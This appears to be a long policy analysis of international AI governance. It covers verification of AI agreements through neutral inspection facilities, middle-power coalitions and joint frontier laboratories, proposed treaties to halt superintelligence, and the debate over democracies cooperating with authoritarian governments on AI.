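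The best proposal is to give inspectors an answer without showing them the evidence behind it. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and monitor. The developer would bring its model and records, the inspecting government would bring its tests, and neither could see the other's material. Both would examine the testing software beforehand. The result could be as short as "complies" or "does not comply".

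If software couldn't settle a question, a human expert could examine the evidence inside the facility and send out only a verdict. Harack and colleagues suggest that the expert might then have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for several years. They also mention that the expert could live in isolation for years in extreme cases, though they consider this unworkable in most situations.

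Nobody has shown that such a building would be secure against the intelligence agencies of two great powers. The developer would risk a leak of its model, which might do more damage than the violation the inspectors were looking for. Governments could begin with older models, whose theft would matter less.

Some Chinese researchers also want checks that provide evidence while protecting confidential information. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, calls for scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how to run independent checks without exposing model parameters or trade secrets.

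### Who would inspect?

A joint inspection team is probably the simplest choice for an agreement between two countries. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a common inspection agency in 1991. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, so neither government has to rely on an outsider's judgement. But Argentina and Brazil were already becoming friendlier, and American and Chinese inspectors on a joint team would be natural recruits for their own countries' intelligence services.

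A neutral state could supply inspectors or host the shared data centre. Tran's broker states would be candidates, though most depend on American chips or Chinese trade, and either power could pressure them. The host could also seize the data centre, so Harack and colleagues would let each side erase the contents at any time.

An international agency would suit an agreement with many members, because separate teams for every pair of countries would become unmanageable. It could also develop expertise that small states lack. But it would take longer to create, and its members would argue over staff, money and access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, says that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight, but the UN has no power to provide that oversight.

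As in civil aviation, the agency could check whether each national regulator was doing its job, rather than inspect companies itself. Governments with secrets would prefer this, but it would be weak protection against a government that organised the violation itself.

### What each architecture can see

The three architectures start with different information. A supplier that controls exports has sales records and can require more information as a condition of a licence, as the United States did for H200s. But it learns little about chips that its rival makes at home, and export controls give the rival no way to check the supplier. The United States could use export controls to monitor a data centre in Brazil, but China would learn nothing from them about one in Texas.

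A bloc can combine its members' records. The Netherlands knows who buys the most advanced lithography machines, South Korea knows where much of the memory goes, and the United States has the chip designers' customer lists. Together they could build most of a registry without China's help, and share satellite images and intelligence, but they still couldn't send anyone inside a Chinese data centre. Members would also need to trust each other a lot, because their companies compete.

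A multi-aligned arrangement could obtain the most information because it can include both rivals and require them to open their sites to inspection, although it starts with the least. It also needs the strongest safeguards for secrets. China would have to disclose how many chips Huawei makes, and the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors or their instruments into the data centres of companies such as Microsoft and Google. Neither country has agreed to anything like this.

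Governments that distrust each other could start developing verification tools before deciding whether to use them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November 2026, examines how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

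A sensible first trial would use a small cluster of older chips, with American and Chinese engineers trying to cheat each other's devices. If either side succeeded, both would learn about the weakness before a treaty depended on the devices.

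## What can middle powers achieve by acting together?

Middle powers that pool their money and purchases could make themselves harder to cut off from AI. A joint frontier model would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still need American chips. They have little chance of stopping the United States or China from building more powerful systems. So far their governments have issued several joint statements and set up a modest amount of shared computing.

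Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known appeal for joint action at Davos in January 2026. He wanted countries to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (Council on Foreign Relations, *Canada's AI Playbook*, 2026). Hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies. He proposed a different coalition for each issue, made up of "partners who share enough common ground to act together" (quoted in Hague, 2026). Such coalitions could try to build frontier models, keep a choice of suppliers, or restrain the countries leading in AI.

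### After the Davos speech

Canada and the EU signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025, before Carney's speech (EEAS's *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*). In early 2026, Canada and Germany announced a Sovereign Technology Alliance to expand secure computing and train more specialists (ICTbusiness' *Canada and Germany Step Up AI Cooperation*). But in June, a policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa complained that there had been little meaningful follow-up to the speech (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

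The largest step came on 30 October, when Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) launched an "Alliance for the Future" covering trade, minerals, energy, security and digital technology. Canada is also joining EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme, which will give its companies privileged access to the network. EuroHPC has 38 participating countries, 14 supercomputers and a total budget of €8.2 billion, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). TechSpot also reports that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks such cooperation won't help unless it leads to construction closer in scale to the huge American data centres.

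Apertus, a language model, is a smaller project that already works. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 and published its parameters, training data and methods. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, describe how laboratories and cloud companies pooled computers to run the model and offer it free of charge, so a user's question might go to Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia. Pooling computers to run a model is much easier than pooling them to train one, because each question needs only one site, whereas the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. One of the hosts is Amazon's cloud service, so even Apertus relies partly on an American company.

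### Building frontier models jointly

Taylor and Tan would go further and create an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that trains open base models for others to adapt. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for a joint laboratory in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They argue that "AI bridge powers", countries with real AI skills but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone, could build competitive models together.

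The plan doesn't name the members. Most of its examples are European, but its 29 authors include researchers from Canada, South Korea and India. The project would have a few core facilities, and members would contribute money, computing, data or staff in return for access to the models. Appointed managers would run it under the members' oversight, because deciding by consensus has slowed earlier international projects. Outside countries could join as research partners with fewer rights.

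Computing power is the plan's weakest point. Abecassis and colleagues use a count in which the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, about 7% of the American total. They expected five European "gigafactories", with more than 100,000 AI chips each, to close some of the gap by 2027. But the European Commission did not open the tender until 30 July 2026, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects the first sites to start operating around mid-2028. The Blueprint has no dated timetable, though it warns that latecomers may never catch up.

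Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford one such run and cluster, but a laboratory needs many experiments and failed attempts for each successful model. The projection may also be too low. They projected $1.1 billion for the leading run in 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5–10 billion.

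The Blueprint is more persuasive about researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies years ago, so it measures how many researchers a project could try to attract, not how many it already has.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates the cost of the whole project, including the cost of hiring those people. He admits his figures could be off by a lot, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

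| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit opposition from voters and industry | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the existing AI companies in member countries | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
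| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

That is about $125 billion a year, while Brookings expects five US companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. This comparison slightly overstates the project's disadvantage, because the American companies also have to serve billions of users. Leicht thinks a joint laboratory could produce a frontier model about two years after its launch if all went well.

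It would still have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington could refuse the licences. The Blueprint mentions this in a footnote but assumes that access will continue. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which members would threaten to withhold lithography machines, memory chips and materials from the American AI industry. But he expects only the EU, Canada and Australia to join at first, because he thinks Japan and South Korea are too dependent on American security guarantees. Those two countries supply much of the memory and materials, so the coalition most likely to form would rely heavily on one company, the Dutch lithography manufacturer ASML.

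Abecassis and colleagues say the investment would be worthwhile even if the project never reached the frontier, because members would gain researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht disagrees. He argues that a country needs its own frontier model only if Washington restricts access to the best ones, and then a second-rate model won't protect it. Otherwise, buying American models is cheaper. This argument is a little too simple, since a government that lost access for a few months might be glad of a decent substitute. But $500 billion is a lot to pay for one, and Leicht concludes that governments won't do it.

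### Securing choice without matching the leaders

Brookings recommends a less ambitious aim, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would build their own capacity in the layers of the AI stack that matter most to them and accept dependence in the others. Europe, Japan and South Korea would start, and countries such as Canada, India and Britain could join later.

Middle powers could share the cost of training large models, which each country's companies would then adapt to their own language and industries. Factories could contribute without handing over their data, which matters because competing manufacturers would be reluctant to show one another their production records. Each factory would train a copy of the model on its own machines and send back only the changes to the model, which the project would combine to improve the shared model.

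**Portable workloads.** A hospital should be able to move its AI system to another cloud company, or from a closed model to an open-weight one, without rebuilding it. Members would also keep a reserve of advanced chips. If an American supplier then cut off a service, the hospital might have to use a slower or less capable system, but it could stay open.

Under reciprocal procurement, governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories, such as telecoms and robotics, to suppliers from the coalition. A Korean company could bid for European contracts, and vice versa. Airbus benefited from similar commitments when airlines ordered its aircraft before they existed, because a company can borrow against a firm order.

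Procurement is the most original part of the plan. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, so redirecting 1% would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money offered for the gigafactories. But most of this spending has nothing to do with AI. A government that buys a worse product to support an ally is also paying a hidden subsidy, and World Trade Organization rules limit favouritism towards particular countries' suppliers. Brookings would rely on the exceptions for national security, which suit power grids and ports better than office software.

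The coalition would concentrate on those critical systems for commercial reasons too. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and its companies would probably offer lower prices. But a hospital or railway may pay more for a supplier that is subject to a friendly country's courts.

Japan's Noetra project shows the promise and limits of this approach. It has 44 investors and is developing models for robots, factories and other physical systems, with the first major one due around fiscal year 2028. Brookings suggests making it the coalition's first joint project. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which Brookings acknowledges leaves it exposed to American law. The US government could still restrict future chip shipments even though Japan would control the models and data.

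Modular sovereignty is also expensive. Brookings estimates that it would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can plausibly supply tens of billions. The gigafactory tender offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract €20 billion from investors. The total is about $35 billion, or 5% of what the five American companies may spend in one year. Canada has a similar problem. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while the federal government has committed C$2 billion to computing.

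The cost is therefore of the same order as Leicht's moonshot, but half of this plan would be useful even if no one finishes the shared model, because a power grid that can switch between suppliers is safer. That half is also the easier one, and governments may settle for only the easiest parts of it. Brookings cites Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and pilot schemes without producing a competitor to the American companies, and concludes that someone has to be responsible for delivering a product.

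Washington might object even to this. Brookings points out that the term "duplicative initiatives" in Washington's draft exclusivity letter could cover a coalition of US allies. Brookings wants the coalition's members to present their plans as strengthening supply chains, and to keep working within Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's.

### Restraining the leaders

Some middle powers want to influence what the leading AI companies build, as well as what they sell. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with outside experts involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and to consider a new international body that could verify compliance. Canada,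 Germany, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The EU could enforce part of this by making tests a condition of selling models in its large market. That would affect what American companies release in Europe, but not the more powerful systems they use internally.

A proposed treaty among middle powers is much more drastic. It aims to stop every country, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, and it would work as follows:

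1. Members accept limits on their own AI research and a system for verifying them.
2. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If a country crosses an agreed red line, all members impose the agreed penalty together. Penalties rise from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
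4. In extreme cases, members may treat dangerous AI research as if it were an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

Middle powers could form a coalition that puts countries outside it at a greater disadvantage as more countries join. Acting together also makes it harder for a superpower to retaliate against one member at a time. In theory, each superpower could eventually gain by joining before its rival, because the last one outside would face the whole coalition alone.

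The population threshold would be hard to reach. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30% of world output but only around 9% of its population. They would need India, or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia. Those countries have said much more about getting access to AI than about stopping it, and India didn't even sign the September statement.

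The penalties also look too weak to bind a superpower. The coalition's strongest penalty would be to stop selling lithography machines, memory and materials, which would slow the production of new chips but wouldn't affect those that American companies already own. The United States could respond by withholding chips, cloud services and military protection, and China by withholding rare earths. In Nordhaus's climate model, penalties stopped working once compliance became expensive enough, and a government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would tolerate heavy penalties. According to the proposal, even complete isolation might fail at that stage. The last resort it offers is force against a nuclear power, which is hardly credible.

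They want to act early for that reason, while pressure is easier to apply and superpowers are less committed. But early on, fewer governments are frightened enough to cut their trade with the United States.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt to superintelligence could work without every country, as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible, but the coalition would have to include the United States, since American companies design most of the chips and run most of the clouds. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests building a system of restraint around a US-China agreement, with each country bringing in its allies. It adds that leaders worried enough to limit their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish countries that cheat. Middle powers have less to give up, so their willingness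 to limit themselves would be weaker evidence that they would punish cheating.

Even a successful halt might not last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. It argues that steering how AI develops and spreading knowledge of how to make it safe are more promising, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of their systems. Middle powers could fund some of that research without anyone's permission. They could also help prepare a US-China agreement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

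### Coalitions, downloads or a deal with Washington

Many governments may be better off using existing AI models than building their own. Anyone can download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the best public closed ones, and money that a country spends on matching an existing model isn't available for teaching its hospitals and companies to use one. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a similar case for Britain and Canada to work together on putting AI to use.

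Abecassis and colleagues reply that open-weight models can come with restrictive licences, and that security agencies may stop companies from releasing future ones. Both are reasonable concerns about defence and future models. They matter less for everyday work, where a government can keep using a model it has already downloaded, even as that model gradually falls behind newer ones.

Middle powers could instead bargain with Washington for access to the most capable models. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends that Britain make its continued access valuable to both the US government and the AI companies, while preparing to lose it. Leicht also prefers access deals to his own moonshot, at least for now. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. BetaKit reported that Carney himself agreed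 the United States could lead a coalition on AI, which suggests he doesn't see middle-power cooperation as a substitute for dealing with Washington.

Washington may not keep such deals. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users. The paper argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If the lead stays small, downloading those alternatives is enough. If progress is fast and the lead grows, countries will need something that makes Washington reluctant to exclude them. The paper therefore recommends finding a chokepoint in the supply chain, which would help most in this worst case but is useful in almost every other case too.

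Coalitions can help middle powers, few of which have much leverage alone. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours small groups whose members make different parts of the same product. Her example is optical components for AI chips, which draw on French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies. Middle powers can also coerce each other. Liu describes how Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and how South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers.

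The most useful coalition might therefore be one that bargains together. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each negotiate alone, Washington can offer one of them a better deal to abandon the others. Together they could ask for notice before any cut-off, continued service for hospitals and power grids, and a fixed period in which to switch suppliers. They could do this without threatening to stop exports, and bargaining together would cost far less than building a frontier laboratory. The notice and switching period would also give them time to move to the portable systems and open-weight models they ought to be preparing anyway.

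## Should democracies cooperate on AI with authoritarian governments?

Democracies have good reason to work with authoritarian governments on dangers that cross borders, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, and to refuse to sell them tools for controlling their own people. Most of the argument is about cases between these two. Some leaders of AI companies want democracies to form a coalition that keeps advanced chips and models from China. Critics reply that such a coalition would divide the world, ignore poorer countries and do nothing about the risks from Chinese developers.

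### The entente argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for a coalition of democracies in a 2024 essay, calling it an "entente". *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes his plan, in which democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually be better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

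Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a broader role for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate testing of dangerous models, defend one another, and work together on drug approvals and unemployment. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Democracies would join first, followed by countries less similar to them that are willing to meet the standards, and ideally by the whole world.

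The argument is strongest for mistakes that nobody can undo. A dictator today needs soldiers and police officers, some of whom may refuse to fire on a crowd. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit and make a repressive government almost impossible to overthrow. If one group of countries is going to lead in AI, the safer leaders are governments that voters and courts can correct.

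The case for a coalition of democracies assumes that AI will give its owners decisive power, that a country's political system predicts how it will use that power, and that the coalition will stay united and democratic.

### The call at the G7 summit

At a closed lunch with world leaders during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to two anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and components that excluded China, and cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

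OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", but his colleague Chris Lehane told reporters that the forum would be for "different democratic countries" and that the United States would lead it. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Lehane adds that setting standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. That access would be something valuable the group could withhold from outsiders, as Nordhaus's theory of clubs requires.

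The lunch produced no binding commitments. In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials and regulators to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on weapons research. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so the leading country might keep widening its lead.

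However, the best public Chinese models are months behind the American ones, not three years. A decisive advantage would therefore have to come from far more compute, or from progress so fast that a few months made a huge difference. Both are possible. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a country that is losing can still threaten to use them. Amodei replies that AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, but he isn't sure either is feasible.

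The premise also creates a problem for the coalition. If coming second in AI leaves a country militarily helpless, China has strong reason to go to great lengths to avoid it, and little reason to trust a coalition that offers it a deal from a position of strength.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and who sells it?

The best evidence on whether political systems predict the use of AI comes from trade in surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that China exports substantially more of this technology than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, and to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no such bias in imports of AI from the United States or of other advanced technologies from China.

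According to WIRED's 2023 report on the study, among 1,636 AI export deals reaching 136 countries, Chinese companies had 201 deals involving facial recognition and American companies had 128. China led by 57% in facial recognition but only 16% in AI as a whole, where it had 250 deals to America's 215. Beraja and colleagues suggest that China's own surveillance state helped create this advantage by giving companies a large customer and huge government datasets.

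The study also found that these imports coincide with a broader decline in the buyers' institutions. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is already becoming more repressive would probably both buy cameras and arrest journalists. Counting deals doesn't show how many people a system watches or what the police do with the results.

Democracies also supply and use a lot of surveillance technology. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. About 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, partly because rich countries can afford more of it. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to Chinese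 buyers, including facial recognition for Shanghai's police. Israel licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus, which is phone spyware rather than AI, and researchers found it on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI within the EU but doesn't stop European companies from selling the same systems elsewhere.

The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A country's political system helps predict whether it will buy surveillance AI from China, and it affects whether courts and newspapers can stop abuses. But it is a poor predictor of who owns the cameras, and democracies can't be relied on to refuse a sale.

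### Would the coalition stay united and democratic?

The US order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models came five days before the G7 lunch and made no exception for allies. Zach Meyers of CERRE said such a cut-off could put Europe or Canada "in an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Mark Carney responded that Canada needed to "build out and diversify". It will be hard to persuade members of a coalition not to prepare alternatives if its leader can cut them off overnight.

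Some critics don't accept that the United States should lead at all. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a government that had recently invaded another country. BetaKit quotes a policy advocate who had met staff at leading American AI companies and said those staff doubted that their government was "a reliable, good-faith actor".

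Amodei shares part of this worry. His January 2026 essay ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to misuse AI to seize power, followed by democracies with competitive AI industries, ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres. AI tools need few people to operate them, so a small group in a democracy could bypass the usual safeguards. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He asks only for great caution and guardrails on autonomous weapons and AI strategic planning, because democracies may need these tools for defence.

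Amodei says coalition members must have safeguards similar to the ones he proposes for the United States, which include closing a loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' personal data from private companies. So by his own account, the United States, which would lead the coalition, doesn't yet have all the safeguards that members would need. He doesn't say who would judge whether a country qualified, or what would happen if a member stopped qualifying. These gaps matter because members can become less democratic. V-Dem classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy for years while it remained in both the EU and NATO, neither of which has a procedure for expelling members.

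### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the closest thing to a treaty against AI-powered repression. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join.

Governments that join the convention must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights and democratic processes. They must assess and reduce risks, give people enough information to challenge important decisions, offer effective remedies, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. For other private companies, each government can apply the convention's rules or choose different measures that serve the same purpose. Members meet to review progress,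 but there is no special court and there are no fines.

The convention's largest gap is national security. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence. An intelligence agency could therefore use AI to analyse millions of people's messages without being bound by the convention's main duties. People in Council of Europe countries could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but Americans and Canadians could not.

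The convention's signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States, which signed under President Biden. China has not signed. Georgia has signed, but V-Dem rates it as an autocracy and it later became a founder of WAICO, so a signature is weak evidence of how a government behaves. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. It had not met that threshold by the end of 2025. The Council of Europe's treaty office publishes the current count.

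### The view from outside the coalition

Chinese critics argue that a coalition of democracies would cause the division it claims to protect against. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report written mainly by Chinese institutions, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) say that a "zero-sum game mindset" makes countries less willing and able to respond to shared risks. They want a system centred on the UN, and argue that technology controls have failed to stop AI from spreading, a claim that is truer of models than of compute.

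In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui question Amodei's motives. They point out that compulsory testing would burden smaller competitors but change little for Anthropic, which already tests its models extensively. They also object that he would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, even though such weapons also endanger people abroad. A commercial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The objection about weapons is stronger, because a government outside the coalition would have no assurance that members wouldn't use such weapons against it.

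In *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Xu calls Western-led efforts "partial and often exclusionary" and praises WAICO for setting no ideological conditions. Having no such conditions makes WAICO easier to join, but it also means a government can join without promising its own citizens anything.

Countries other than China also complain of exclusion. At a 2025 summit in Brazil, the leaders of BRICS called for AI governance centred on the UN and for rules that meet the needs of the global South. At the Évian summit, the heads of about a dozen technology companies attended a lunch at which most of the world's governments had no seat. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, observed that AI companies took part in the summit "almost on a level with national leaders".

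Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, notes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits. Yet many of them have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, so an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack could hurt them most. Ryan wants these countries to help set testing and reporting standards, and wants a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems. The first proposal is realistic, but the second has little chance while the United States opposes even a UN scientific panel.

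### Leaving out a frontier developer

A coalition that excludes China would still be exposed to the consequences of a Chinese accident. The weakest-link problem also applies here. If a model helps terrorists make a pathogen, it matters little which country trained it. Amodei's plan would require independent tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before a model's release, but only inside the coalition.

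Tegmark goes further and argues that the entente would make an accident more likely. If democracies race to build AI that can match people at nearly every task, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so winning would not leave a country better off as it would in an ordinary arms race. He would rather each country set safety standards in its own interest, allow AI tools that meet them, and hold back systems it can't control. The United States and China could then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

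The disagreement depends largely on how much racing would change the chances of two disasters. Suppose that without a race there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI and a 20% chance that an authoritarian government comes to dominate the world. If racing changes these to 15% and 5%, the total danger falls from 30% to 20%. If racing instead changes them to 30% and 5%, the total rises to 35%. These numbers are invented, and adding them means counting the two disasters as equally bad and assuming that only one can happen. But the example shows why two people who both fear dictatorship can disagree about the entente.

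Amodei can reply that a comfortable lead would give democracies time to be careful. That is a fair point, but the lead is currently short, and a coalition that won't negotiate with China can't ask it to slow down too.

Amodei describes himself as "generally a skeptic" about international cooperation on AI, but he thinks restraint on biological weapons might be possible even with adversaries, because dictatorships don't want bioterrorism either. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

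### What democracies owe people under authoritarian rule

The first moral objection to cooperation is complicity. A company that sells a police force software to identify protesters shares responsibility for the arrests. Joint projects can also make a repressive government look respectable, and cooperation may harm third parties. *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, a short forum post, raises the concern that great powers might stay silent about places such as Tibet and Ukraine in exchange for cooperation on AI.

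The case for cooperation also starts with the citizens of autocracies, who didn't choose their government and would be among the victims of an AI accident there. They also need medicines and reliable hospitals, and a coalition that reserved AI's benefits for its members would deny them some of those improvements. Their government may represent them badly at an international meeting, but excluding it wouldn't give them a better representative.

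These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different kinds of exchange. Democracies could share safety research and incident warnings with any government while withholding tools of repression. For example, they could warn China about a runaway AI agent without helping it arrest anyone, and refuse to sell facial recognition to its police without making an accident more likely. Nuclear policy already combines the two approaches. International inspectors work in countries with very different political systems, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes China, restricts sales of sensitive equipment.

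### Where the line is hard to draw

Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. In some models, they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Everyone would be safer if Chinese developers used good classifiers too, but a developer could also train one to detect and block criticism of the government. Sharing the method with China would add little to its already enormous power to censor. Giving a complete system to a small autocracy with few engineers could add a lot, so whether to share depends on what the recipient can already do.

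A channel for reporting AI incidents could help authoritarian governments identify dissidents. For example, a government might report that hackers are using an American model to attack its power grid and ask who owns the accounts, one of which belongs to an exiled journalist. Governments have similarly used Interpol's wanted notices to pursue dissidents abroad, even though its constitution forbids political cases. An incident channel could share the technical signs of an attack immediately and leave requests for names to the courts. This would slow down some genuine investigations, and the technical details could still expose people, since even a server address can sometimes identify a person.

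A general-purpose data centre is hard to limit to harmless uses, because the same chips can forecast floods, read hospital scans and search street-camera footage for a face. A supplier can ban face searches in a contract, but enforcing the ban means monitoring customers closely, and Amodei points out that a government could seize the building. Researchers have tested technical checks that can tell training from other work, but they have not shown that these checks can tell a hospital's images from the police's. Denying all advanced chips to authoritarian governments would avoid the problem, but hospitals would lose access to them too. Washington has not tried to do that, and its known conditions for selling chips to the UAE mainly concerned Chinese equipment and investments, not surveillance of people living there.
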